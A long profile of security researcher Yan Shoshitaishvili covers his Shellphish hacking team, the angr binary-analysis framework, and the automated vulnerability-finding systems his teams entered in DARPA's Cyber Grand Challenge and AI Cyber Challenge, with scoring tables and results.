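# Yan Shoshitaishvili: from hacking research at UC Santa Barbara to Arizona State University

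## Who is Yan Shoshitaishvili, and how did he become a security researcher?

Yan Shoshitaishvili, known to other hackers as Zardus, is an associate professor of computer science at Arizona State University, where he studies how software can find, exploit and repair flaws in other software. He earned his doctorate at UC Santa Barbara in 2017. While there, he captained Shellphish, a hacking team of students and professors, and built angr, an open-source toolkit for analysing programs, with his labmates. In 2016 he led Shellphish to third place in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, for hacking systems that ran without human help. He later created pwn.college, a website where people learn to hack by practising.

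### What a hacking contest asks of a player

Much of his research concerns binaries, which are programs in the machine code that a processor runs. A binary usually comes without its source code, so anyone who wants to know what it does has to work that out from the machine code. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something it should not. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability.

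*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program, only a few lines long, that reads a name, stores it in a space of 20 bytes (one byte per letter) and prints a greeting. The next four bytes in memory hold the return address, which is the place in the code where the processor should continue after the greeting. "Antonio" fits in the space, but the program doesn't limit the length of the name. If someone types 24 letter As, the last four overwrite the return address. The processor then tries to continue at an address made of As, and the program crashes.

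The missing length check is the vulnerability. A crash by itself is mostly a nuisance. To turn it into an exploit, the attacker fills the first 20 bytes with machine instructions instead of a name, and the next four with the address of those instructions, so that the processor jumps to them and runs them. A patch could simply cut off every name at 20 characters.

Capture the flag is a contest built on tasks like this one. The organisers hide a secret token, the flag, on a machine that runs a flawed program, and a player who breaks in submits the flag as proof. Bianchi (2015), in *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, distinguishes "jeopardy" contests, in which teams solve separate puzzles, from "attack-defense" contests, in which every team runs its own copy of the same flawed services and must patch its copy while breaking into everyone else's.

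### From Rensselaer to Santa Barbara

Shoshitaishvili has been hacking since the age of eight, according to Black Hat's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, the security conference's 2015 speaker biography of him. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, according to SoS-VO's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, a profile on a site for security researchers.

As a computer science student, Shoshitaishvili took up capture the flag and learned assembly, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions, through a series of hacking challenges. He singles out learning assembly this way as "absolutely game-changing for me" in Arizona State University's *The next generation of cybersecurity pros drills in the dojo*, because it showed him the workings of a computer in a way he had not seen before. It also helps explain his later career, in which research, contests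 and teaching are closely linked.

At UC Santa Barbara he joined the Computer Security Lab, or SecLab, where professors Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel advised his doctorate. The lab studied malicious software, attacks through web pages and, increasingly, binaries. It also tried to make software that outsiders could use. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues admit that most academic code works just well enough to test an idea and is almost unusable afterwards. They call SecLab one of the exceptions and cite two of its earlier services: Wepawet, which examined web pages for malicious JavaScript, and Anubis, which analysed suspicious programs.

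### Shellphish

The lab was also unusual in that its members competed in hacking contests. Vigna had been running such contests for students since 2001. According to UC Santa Barbara's *iCTF*, a history of the contest that grew out of these, fourteen teams from around the United States took part in the first wide-area edition in December 2003, and teams from Austria, Germany, Italy and Norway joined the next year.

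The security blogger Richard (2005) interviewed Vika Felmetsger, who was about to begin the second year of a doctorate under Vigna, in *Interview with Def Con CTF Winning Team Member Vika Felmetsger*. Felmetsger said that every student in Vigna's network security course wrote working exploits against real programs on a closed test network, and that the class included two contests in which Felmetsger played. When asked how one joined Shellphish, Felmetsger replied that nobody really did, because everyone in the research group was a member.

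That summer, before Shoshitaishvili joined, the team won the contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. Players regard the contest as the world championship. Around 180 entrants had tried to qualify, UC Santa Barbara reported, and eight teams played the final. Each team received a server with an unknown number of vulnerabilities, and they attacked one another for three days. Vigna led the winning team, and Kruegel, then an assistant professor in Vienna, played on it.

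Shellphish's members give different dates for its beginnings. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Bianchi, Borgolte and colleagues, 2017), which Shoshitaishvili co-wrote, dates the team to 2005, when Vigna founded it to play at DEF CON with graduate students. The Shellphish Support Syndicate, an organisation that helps the team compete, uses the same year. But Bianchi put the start in 2004, and so did the team's talk at a December 2015 congress of the CCC, the German hackers' association. A "dozen years" counted back from 2015 would give 2003. The oldest and best evidence is UC Santa Barbara's 2005 announcement of the victory, which mentioned that its team had come second the year before. The team therefore existed by 2004, and the later date may have stuck because the team won in 2005.

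Bianchi and colleagues describe a loop they call "hackademic", in which contests gave the lab's students ideas for research, the research produced papers and tools, and the students took the tools back into the contests. Vigna had made a similar point after the win in 2005, telling Information Security News that the game called for skills that both security researchers and hackers need, including automating attacks and analysing a completely unfamiliar system.

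Ruoyu "Fish" Wang, one of Shoshitaishvili's closest collaborators, recalled "big, huge arguments" in 2014 over whether to enter DARPA's contest. "Basically, we are a research team," he told Fernandez (2016) in *Cyber-Gladiators*, and it was not clear what the contest would add to their research. The team registered a few minutes before the deadline.

### The captain and the tools

In *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, a 2015 talk at the Taiwanese hacker conference HITCON, Shoshitaishvili mapped the team's members over the years. His own nickname, Zardus, first appears on the map some time between 2006 and 2011. Shellphish began in one lab in Santa Barbara and spread to Vienna, Boston, London, the French institute Eurecom and Arizona State as students graduated and took jobs.

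His university profile, Arizona State University's *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, now lists him as Captain Emeritus. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who call the team "a disorganized collection of hackers", describe the captain's role most clearly in their account of the Cyber Grand Challenge. A professor set the long-term direction and managed the people, while a "tactical captain" ran the technical work from day to day. They do not name the captain, but it was presumably Shoshitaishvili, since he led the team's entry.

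Shoshitaishvili's HITCON talk is mostly a humorous account of failure that makes fun of people who would rather write tools than play. He suggested that a normal team practises before a contest, hacks during it and parties afterwards, whereas Shellphish wrote tools before the contest, debugged them during it and planned new ones afterwards.

He then went through the contests year by year. At DEF CON in 2005, Felmetsger was what the interview calls a "human IDS", or intrusion detection system. He watched the network traffic for attacks so that the team could patch the hole and sometimes use the same attack against its rivals. In 2009 Shellphish had software for a similar job, which monitored the requests that programs make to the operating system. Zardus summed up the result as "0% SLA" and "-2 hackers". SLA, or service-level agreement, measures how much of the time a team's services work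 when the contest organisers check them, so zero means that the defence had, in effect, taken down everything it was meant to protect. The missing hackers were presumably busy keeping the tool running. In 2010 the team tried DTrace, a program for tracing what a running system does, and lost another two hackers. The result for 2011 was 0% SLA and four hackers lost, and for 2012 and after it was 0% again.

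These are punchlines for an audience of hackers and shouldn't be read as a scoring record. Still, the pattern was real enough for him to build a talk on it, and some of the tools lasted longer than the contests they spoiled. He listed seven that anyone could download. Three were under his own account on the code-sharing site GitHub: preeny, which changes how a program behaves during testing; idalink, which lets scripts control a commercial tool for reading binaries; and memcurses. Teammates published others, such as shellnoob and xrop. The last on the list was angr, which had several authors and became by far the most important. Near the end of the talk, he asked whether the team's tools could "finally help us" in contests.

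### Collaborators and early papers

Two people from those years, Wang and Adam Doupé, matter most for what came later. Wang appears on the team map between 2011 and 2014 and first published with Shoshitaishvili in 2013. Doupé belonged to the same generation of Shellphish players as Shoshitaishvili and had moved to Arizona State by the time of the 2015 talk. The three still work together. By October, *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, listed 16 publications from 2026, and 12 of them carry all three names. Doupé and Shoshitaishvili also host a podcast about hacking contests and interviewed Wang for the episode *Chatting with Fish from Shellphish* (adamd and Zardus, 2026).

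His first paper came out in 2012, and by the end of 2015 there were ten. Vigna is an author of all ten and Kruegel of eight. Shoshitaishvili is first author of three, which in this field usually marks the person who did most of the work. The subjects are surprisingly scattered:

- *Blacksheep* (2012), with Antonio Bianchi as first author, is about finding a hacked computer in a crowd of near-identical ones, where the infected machine should stand out by its differences.
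- *Steal This Movie* (2013), which Wang led, shows how to get around the copy protection of streaming services automatically. A player has to decrypt a film before it can show it, so somewhere in the running program the unprotected film exists.
- *Revolver* (2013) deals with malicious web scripts that their writers have altered to slip past detectors.
- *Do you feel lucky?* (2014), his first as lead author and written with Doupé, examines how people in computer security trade risk against reward.
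- *Portrait of a Privacy Invasion* (2015), also his as lead author, left software flaws aside for a question of privacy.

Other papers from 2014 cover the kits that criminals use to attack web browsers and the protection of single sign-on, which lets people use one account on many websites. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014), which Shoshitaishvili wrote with Vigna, Doupé and others, describes the lab's experience of running its own contest.

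His research narrowed in 2015, when two of his three papers were about binaries. His dissertation begins with one of them, *Firmalice*, which he led. *Firmalice* describes a system that searches firmware, the software built into devices such as smart power meters, for ways around the login.

### The dissertation

In *Building a Base for Cyber-autonomy* (2017), Shoshitaishvili took on the problem that the amount of software keeps growing and software is spreading into everything, while "manual analysis by rare, talented hackers cannot scale". If people cannot check it all, machines will have to do much of the checking.

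He argues that no single technique is enough for this, and that progress comes from combining them. He first did so in his work on firmware. A backdoor in a power meter is often a logic flaw, in which the program runs as written but lets in someone it should keep out. Such a flaw may not cause a crash that a tester could detect, so he defined what counts as a backdoor and combined two ways of looking for one. Static analysis examines code without running it, and can cover a great deal of code. Symbolic execution steps through the code with unknowns in place of the inputs, then solves for the inputs that reach a chosen point.

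He then generalised this work in angr, a framework in which researchers can combine many such techniques. He considers it his main contribution. A fully automatic system built on angr then competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. He uses "I" when describing the firmware technique and "we" when describing the system that competed.

Third place was a good result, but the contest convinced Shoshitaishvili that even a system combining the best available techniques had serious limitations. In the last part of his dissertation, he therefore brought people back in, so that they would help where the automation fell short without making the whole process as slow as manual work. He and his colleagues later described this as a reversal of the traditional arrangement, in which a human analyst runs the investigation and assigns particular jobs to tools. The automatic system instead runs the investigation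 and assigns particular jobs to humans, some of whom need not be experts.

Arizona State University hired Shoshitaishvili before he had finished his PhD. UC Santa Barbara's *PhD Candidate Yan Shoshitaishvili has accepted a faculty position* describes him as still working in the lab with Kruegel and Vigna. Later in 2017, he spoke about the project in *Achieving Cyber-autonomy* (Shoshitaishvili, 2017), a talk at CactusCon, an Arizona hacker conference. By then he was an assistant professor at Arizona State, where Doupé was already teaching.

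## What did he build at UC Santa Barbara, and how does it work?

Most of Shoshitaishvili's work at UC Santa Barbara was on angr and the systems he and his labmates built on top of it. Driller uses angr to find inputs that crash a program. Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge, used Driller to look for vulnerabilities and angr for much of its other work. HaCRS then added human helpers to Mechanical Phish.

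All of this was group work. In *Sailing the Seas of the Science of Security*, the slides for a keynote he gave after moving to Arizona State, Shoshitaishvili counts 42 contributors to angr between the project's start in August 2013 and his doctoral defence four years later. He mentored 15 of them. One slide, titled "'My' angr projects" (the quotation marks around "My" are his), lists ten research projects that improved angr along the way.

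### angr, step by step

Academic code was so rarely reusable that researchers who wanted to build on an earlier method often had to start from nothing. In their 2016 paper *(State of) The Art of War*, Shoshitaishvili, Ruoyu Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a shared toolkit. Besides the two professors, their co-authors included Christopher Salls, Nick Stephens, Audrey Dutcher and John Grosen, who all worked on the later systems too.

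In a good small example on the angr project's website, a program asks for a username and password and lets in anyone who types a certain hidden password. The task is to find an input that gains access, using only the program's binary.

1. angr loads the file. A module called CLE ("CLE Loads Everything") lays out the program and its libraries in memory, much as an operating system would.
2. It translates the machine code. Different processors have different instructions, so angr turns them all into VEX, a common intermediate language borrowed from Valgrind, an existing toolkit for examining programs. An analysis written for VEX then works on binaries for several kinds of processor.
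3. It recovers the control flow, which is a map of the blocks of code and the jumps between them. The hard cases are jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs. angr goes back up to eight blocks from such a jump, runs that stretch symbolically, and solves for the possible destinations. If there are too many, it tries again with more of the surrounding code.
4. It runs the program on symbolic values. The password is now eight unknown bytes. Where the program compares it with the hidden one, angr splits the run in two: in one copy they match, in the other they don't. Each copy keeps a list of the conditions that led to it.
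5. When a copy reaches the code that lets the user in, angr passes its conditions to a solver called Z3, which looks for actual bytes that satisfy all of them.

Six lines of Python can do this, and they return the hidden password, SOSNEAKY. The returned username is eight zero bytes because the password works with any username.

The modules in angr are separate, so researchers can swap or recombine them. Shoshitaishvili and his colleagues wanted a typical published technique to take about a week to rebuild on angr. They rebuilt an automatic exploit generator in a weekend, a method for merging paths in eight days, and a tool for getting exploits past modern defences in about three weeks.

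### Guessing and solving

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Symbolic execution, as in steps 4 and 5, solves for an input instead. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, in *Driller*, a 2016 paper and talk, illustrate the difference with a small puzzle. A program reads a number x and prints "You win!" only if

x > 10 and x² = 152399025.

If x can be any 32-bit number, only one of about four billion values works. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer the lab used, improves on random guessing by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the program and making small changes to it. That doesn't help here, because 12344 takes the program down the same path as 57, so AFL can't detect that 12344 is closer. A solver can work out the answer from the conditions themselves. The square leaves 12345 and −12345, and the first condition rules out the negative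 number.

Symbolic execution isn't always practical because the number of paths it has to follow can grow too large, a problem called path explosion. Take a program that reads 100 letters and crashes if exactly 25 of them are B. Symbolic execution follows two possibilities for each letter, B or not B, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. AFL handles this program much better because it tracks how often the program counts a B and ignores where in the input the Bs are.

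### How Driller alternates the two

Stephens and colleagues think of a program as a set of compartments separated by checks that only a few exact values can pass. Within a compartment, most inputs do something useful, so fuzzing explores it quickly. Driller uses AFL to explore the compartments and angr to find inputs that pass the checks.

AFL runs until it has made a set number of changes without reaching anything new. angr then replays the inputs that AFL flagged as interesting. It fixes every byte of the input to the value AFL used, so there is only one path to follow and no path explosion. At each branch, it checks whether AFL has ever gone the other way. If not, angr briefly lets the bytes vary, solves for an input that would go that way, and gives it to AFL to continue from.

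One of the contest programs, for example, models electrical circuits. AFL stopped after reaching 58 blocks of code, because the program needed the number 13980 or 809110 before it would do anything else, and angr supplied both. After a second round of solving, AFL found another 271 blocks, and a third round led to 74 more, including code that adds circuit components. The program crashed after about two and a quarter hours.

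The full test used 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, with up to 24 hours for each. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 and AFL alone crashed 68. Driller crashed 77, including six that neither method had crashed on its own. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, but angr found new inputs for 13 of them, and nine of those programs then crashed.

That is a useful but modest gain of about 13% over plain fuzzing. The system also matched the best team in the qualifying round, though Stephens and colleagues point out that they had more time to prepare and could refine it as they went. Some checks still block it. If a program checks a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the rest of the input), angr may get past it once, but the next change AFL makes to the data means the hash no longer matches.

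Stephens is first author of *Driller* and Shoshitaishvili is seventh of nine, so it is better described as a lab project he worked on than as his invention.

### Comparing the techniques fairly

*The Art of War*, on which he is first author, compares these results with those of other methods. Earlier comparisons had tested one group's tool against another's, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the method or the programming. Shoshitaishvili and his colleagues rebuilt the methods on angr and ran them on the same 126 programs. Apart from AFL, the analyses shared over 90% of their code.

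| Technique | Real flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution | 16 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution with path merging | 11 | 0 |
| Fuzzing with AFL | 68 | 0 |
| Driller | 77 | 0 |
| Value-set analysis | 27 | 130 |
| Symbolic execution of single functions | 25 | 346 |

The last two methods do not produce a crashing input. Value-set analysis, a static method, estimates which values each piece of memory could hold. The other method runs functions one at a time, without information about how the program would normally call them. Both can in theory cover more code, but most of what they reported was wrong.

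Fuzzing's success surprised the authors, because researchers at the time favoured symbolic execution. When they looked at the crashes, they found that symbolic execution mostly reached flaws near the start of a program, before the number of paths became unmanageable. Merging paths helped with some programs, but it produced complicated formulas that slowed the solver.

Existing methods did much worse at turning crashes into exploits, succeeding on only four of the 126 programs. Many of the planted flaws were not exploitable, since the qualifying round had required only crashes, but Shoshitaishvili and his co-authors still called the state of the art "fairly basic".

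### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA announced the contest in October 2013. Entrants had to build a cyber reasoning system, which finds vulnerabilities and proves or patches them with no human help. More than a hundred teams took part in the qualifying round in June 2015. Bianchi and colleagues recall that Shellphish built its entry in two and a half weeks and that the entry "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash". Shellphish was still one of seven teams to qualify, and it received $750,000 to build a system for the final.

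The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It introduced 82 sets of flawed programs over 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. The programs ran on DECREE, a tiny operating system made for the contest. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to take control of a rival's program or read four bytes of its secret data.

In each round, a team's score for each program was the product of three numbers:

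- availability, from 0 to 100, for how well the program still worked;
- security, which was 2 if no rival had exploited the program and 1 if any had;
- evaluation, from 1 to 2, which rose with the number of rivals that the team exploited.

A healthy program therefore earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points if nobody attacked it, and 100 if a rival broke in. Installing a patch set availability to zero for one round, so a team that patched a safe program lost 200 points and came out ahead only if the patch then prevented more than two rounds of successful attacks.

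### What Mechanical Phish did well and badly

The team grew from ten people to thirteen, who each spent an average of just under three months on the system. It ran on 64 computers, and its main parts were these:

- Driller searched for inputs that crash a program.
- PovFuzzer and Rex turned crashes into exploits. PovFuzzer changed one byte at a time to see which ones controlled the crash, which was quick but crude. Rex traced the crash in angr and solved for bytes that would take over the program.
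- Colorguard looked for inputs that make a program leak secret data without crashing.
- Patcherex rewrote binaries to protect them. One of its methods stores return addresses in encrypted form, so an attacker who overwrites one can't easily choose where the processor goes next.
- Meister decided which jobs to run, and Farnsworth was the database through which all the parts exchanged results.

In the final, Mechanical Phish captured the most flags (402) and exploited the most sets of programs (15). Rivals exploited 12 of its own sets, the fewest for any team. But it came third with 254,452 points, behind Mayhem (270,042), built by the company ForAllSecure, and Xandra (262,036), from the team TECHx. The prize for third place was another $750,000.

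Bianchi and colleagues mostly blame their patching strategy. They expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so their system patched nearly all of them once, but all the systems together exploited about a quarter. Ten of their system's 78 patches broke the program and seven slowed it down too much, and a timing bug made the system submit some patches more than once. It lost about 17,000 points because of the rounds of downtime.

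The authors recalculated the final under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| What Mechanical Phish did | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |
| Connect and do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

The team calls this fantasy, since its rivals could also find chances they had missed. Mayhem was out of action for most of the second half and still won. But the last row of the table is a good reason not to read much into the final ranking. The flag counts are a better measure of how well the systems could hack.

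Mechanical Phish also had ordinary bugs. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a stray line of code switched off an exploit tool for any challenge made up of several binaries. Another bug stopped the analysis of network traffic after 15 rounds. The team did not join the parts together until the last minute. Shortly after a slide titled "Code Freeze?", Shoshitaishvili's keynote has a slide marked 23:54 on 2 August, about 15 hours before the teams lost access to their machines.

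After the contest, Shellphish published the whole system. The team calls it "a glorified research prototype" that could handle Linux programs only if they made very few kinds of request to the operating system.

### Adding people back in

The autonomous systems had some simple weaknesses, such as being unable to identify what a program was for. Shoshitaishvili and Salls therefore worked with Michael Weissbacher, Lukas Dresel, Wang, Kruegel and Vigna to build a version of Mechanical Phish that requests help from people. They described it in *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017).

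HaCRS, the human-assisted cyber reasoning system, gives human helpers small jobs called tasklets. A helper sees a short description of a program, examples of earlier sessions, and a window for typing to it, and tries to make the program do something it has not done before. HaCRS also searches the binary for messages the program has not yet been seen to print and offers them as targets. It then passes the helper's input to the fuzzer, which makes further changes to it.

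The researchers tested this on 85 contest programs that people could use by typing text. They recruited just over 300 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and spent about $2,000. Five computer science undergraduates also took part.

| Set-up | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| People alone, including the students | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 28 |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 |
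| Fuzzing and people | 48 |
| All three | 56 |

People with no security training raised the total by 55%, from 36 to 56, even though they found almost nothing by themselves. They helped by supplying sensible starting points. One program takes pizza orders and expects the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The helpers reached 52% of its code, compared with 19% for the automatic methods. Another program stores song lyrics and rejects certain words. It prints a depressing message when it starts, which led the helpers to type the kind of words it was blocking. A fuzzer that started from their inputs found the flaw within an hour, while one that started from the automatic inputs did not.

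The choice of programs makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers left out the many that exchange raw data. Helpers also did badly on a few programs that needed technical knowledge and gave no clues about their purpose, and symbolic execution contributed more on those.

### What the software cost, and who uses it now

Shoshitaishvili credits the contest with turning angr from a research prototype into what he calls a "research vehicle". It brought test cases, publicity and new contributors. But he also says in his slides that doctoral students lose research time when they do engineering, professional engineers are expensive, and undergraduates and master's students burn out. He thought both the arrangement and mentoring could work only with strong support from professors.

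He also lists what the contest left out. DECREE had seven system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system, compared with 387 on a real operating system. Its programs could not store files, and exploits could be simple because most modern defences were missing. Using figures from 2020, he estimates that angr could analyse at most 46% of code, even counting its incomplete support for Java. On the slides, he also asks about angr's most common use, finding bugs, "but do developers even want that?" A bug report is only useful if someone has the time and will to fix the bug.

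angr itself has long outlived the contest. In its first three months as open-source software, it gathered almost 500 stars, which are a kind of bookmark, on GitHub. By October 2026 it had 9,189, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, and developers were still changing the code that month. Stars measure interest better than use, but there are other signs. In 2023 angr was one of four finalists for an impact award at ACSAC (2023), a computer security conference. Portland State University's *Symbolic Execution with angr*, part of a malware course in summer 2026, calls it the "de-facto" open-source platform of its kind. It can now also turn binaries back into readable code that resembles C, Go or Rust, which makes it useful to people who never touch the solver.

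## What has he worked on at Arizona State, and how has AI changed it?

Shoshitaishvili joined Arizona State as an assistant professor in 2017. He still held that rank in July 2022 and was an associate professor by September 2024. When he interviewed, Doupé told him that Arizona State planned to build a security group that no other university could match. Shoshitaishvili called this "a real vision" in Arizona State University's *Fixing the finding of faults* (2022). He expected the university to have more than a dozen security faculty by that autumn.

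His lab is SEFCOM, the Laboratory of Security Engineering for Future Computing, which he shares with Doupé, Wang and Tiffany Bao. He and Doupé also work in the Center for Cybersecurity and Trusted Foundations, which Doupé directs. The four publish together so often that their subjects overlap, but each has a specialty:

- Wang works on turning binaries back into readable code. In ASU News' *NSF-funded project aims to mitigate malware and viruses* (2022), Wang described a project to infer what a compiler did to a program and reverse it, so that analysts can understand malicious software.
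- Bao builds AI tools that help software engineers find vulnerabilities, and won a National Science Foundation career award in 2025, according to ASU News' *Researcher creates AI-powered tools to outsmart hackers* (2025). Bao also leads a project, with Shoshitaishvili as co-investigator, to make symbolic execution more practical.
- Much of Doupé's work with him is about phishing and fraudulent online shops.

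Gail-Joon Ahn, another senior colleague, is associate director of research in their school. Ahn and Shoshitaishvili have written together about phishing, Wi-Fi calling and decoy systems that imitate industrial controllers.

Outside the university, Shoshitaishvili ran the DEF CON contest that Shellphish had once won. He did this from 2018 through 2021 as a founder of a group called the Order of the Overflow. He has also advised the US government through the Technical Advisory Council of CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency.

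### Flaws that testing doesn't reach

In 2022 DARPA gave him a Young Faculty Award, worth $500,000 over two years with a possible $500,000 for a third. He was the fifteenth Arizona State researcher to receive one since the programme began in 2007. The award paid for work on "occluded" bugs, flaws that ordinary testing misses.

Dynamic analysis, which watches a program as it runs, gives results that people can act on, because a crash proves that something is wrong. But it covers only the code that runs, which Shoshitaishvili said is usually just 60%. Static analysis can examine the rest, but is less precise. He addressed this with a system called Resin, named after the material that plugs holes in a boat's hull. Resin uses static analysis to find suspicious places in a program, then cuts out the code around them and runs it as a test.

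The hard part is that a piece of a program run by itself may receive inputs it would never get in normal use. In his 2016 comparison of techniques, running functions one at a time turned up far more false alarms than real flaws. *Arbiter* (Vadayath, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), on which he is last author, is also an attempt to combine static and dynamic analysis of binaries.

One flaw can also hide another. If a program always crashes at the first flaw, no test gets as far as the second. This is the subject of *Fuzz to the Future* (Raj, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024), which Shoshitaishvili wrote with 14 others, including Doupé, Wang and Bao. Later, in the AI Cyber Challenge, a flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, made the program hang so often that fuzzers could not explore the code containing two other flaws.

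His group has also studied what happens after someone finds a flaw. One study, which Arizona State University calls "award-winning", found more than a million vulnerable routers and cameras still online. It is presumably *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (2026), which is about how researchers and firmware makers deal with reported flaws. Its first author is Hui Jun Tay, who is pictured with the university's story about the study, and Shoshitaishvili is one of ten co-authors.

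### How ARTIPHISHELL uses language models

None of Shoshitaishvili's 2023 papers has language models or AI agents in its title. Of the 16 publications listed for 2026 on his dblp page by October, six were about them, judging by their titles. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step.

Part of the change came from the AI Cyber Challenge, which began in 2023. Like the Cyber Grand Challenge, it required systems that worked without human help. But these systems worked on the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, rather than on small binaries written for a contest, and they did not attack one another. They earned up to two points for an input that proved a vulnerability and up to six for a patch, with the value falling by as much as half over time.

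Shellphish's system was called ARTIPHISHELL. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an analysis of the contest based on its records and all seven finalists' code, count 53 components and judge its range of techniques the broadest of any finalist. Its main steps were these:

1. It looked for likely flaws. Language models and conventional tools each scored suspicious parts of the code, and the system combined the scores in a weighted vote.
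2. It created inputs. A language model read the code through which the fuzzer fed data to the program, then wrote a Python script to generate suitable inputs. Language models also wrote grammars, which are rules for the structure of a valid input. The fuzzer could then make changes to inputs that the program would accept.
3. When something crashed, it looked for the cause. One component used a language model. Another used none, and ranked possible causes by combining warnings from static analysis, the trail of function calls that led to the crash, and patterns seen during fuzzing.
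4. It wrote patches in two ways. One patcher let a language model explore the code and revise its work. The other used program analysis to select the relevant code, then asked a language model for a small fix in a single attempt.
5. It rebuilt the program with each patch, replayed the crashing inputs, ran the project's own tests and fuzzed the result for five minutes.
6. It waited at least an hour before submitting, so that it could choose a small set of patches that covered all the crashes known by then.

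In Driller, angr solved for inputs that got the fuzzer past a difficult check. Language models now do part of that job, and can handle obstacles that are awkward to write as equations. Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists solved 22 challenges that ordinary fuzzing could not, mostly thanks to language models. Some of these required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or text that was still dangerous after the program decoded it.

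### His part in the team

About 25 people from Arizona State, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue University built ARTIPHISHELL. Shoshitaishvili, Doupé and Wang organised the company behind the entry, the Shellphish Support Syndicate, and Doupé was its chief executive. Shoshitaishvili, Doupé, Wang and Bao led the Arizona State side of the team, according to ASU News' *Teaching the world to hack (for good)*.

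Vigna and Kruegel guided the effort in Santa Barbara. Aravind Machiry and Antonio Bianchi, both Shellphish veterans, speak for the Purdue group in Purdue University's *Shellphish qualifies for AIxCC Final event with $2-million cash award* (2024). Doctoral students also led much of the team. The Santa Barbara Independent calls Lukas Dresel the team leader, and Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* calls Wil Gibbs its co-leader.

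Shoshitaishvili's Arizona State University biography likewise credits him with leading Shellphish's entry in the 2016 contest but says only that he "helps guide" the team in the new one.

### Fifth of seven

The Syndicate won $1 million in March 2024 to start work. That August, ARTIPHISHELL was one of seven systems out of 42 to advance, and won the team another $2 million. It was the only entry to patch a particular flaw in the web server nginx. "ARTIPHISHELL is a giant leap toward achieving our vision of humans working alongside AI," Shoshitaishvili said in Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition*.

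In the final, the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA announced the results in August 2025, and Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, published each team's spending.

| Team | Points | Language models | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
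| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $631 | $7,100 |

ARTIPHISHELL was billed as an AI system but used surprisingly little AI in the final. Shellphish spent about 19 times as much on computing as on language models, and used only 6% of its language-model budget. But building the system consumed more than 10 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*.

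ARTIPHISHELL lost only 0.1 points for inaccurate submissions, the smallest penalty of any team. Reviewers judged all its patches correct, compared with 83.8% for the winner. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges it happened to patch, so the result doesn't prove that the system had solved the problem of bad patches.

The system's weakness was reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Shellphish "over-engineered" the system, which missed flaws that basic techniques could handle. In their separate tests of some of those techniques, an ordinary fuzzer running on many processors found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given the crashing inputs. A system that applied such methods reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta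 built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working.

Several of the study's authors are at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, so they are not entirely impartial. But their explanation fits Shellphish's own account of why Mechanical Phish came only third in 2016. In both contests, the team was better at hacking than at building a system that could hack unattended.

### How much did the finalists find?

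Reports on the contest give two figures for the share of planted vulnerabilities that the seven systems found between them: 77% and 86%. The second is correct. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave a total of 70 vulnerabilities, and the organisers later corrected it to 63. The number found was 54 in both versions:

54 ÷ 70 = 77%, but 54 ÷ 63 = 86%.

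Zhang and colleagues also count 63. The older figure still appears on the organisers' original slides and in an article by the ACTION AI Institute, which Vigna directs.

The systems patched 43 of the 63 vulnerabilities, or 68%. DARPA at one point describes this as 68% of the vulnerabilities the systems identified, but they patched 80% of those. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

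The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. These totals cover all the teams, so they don't measure ARTIPHISHELL's own results.

### After the contest

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year later. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that no longer existed. They had also tied the parts together so closely that a researcher couldn't combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

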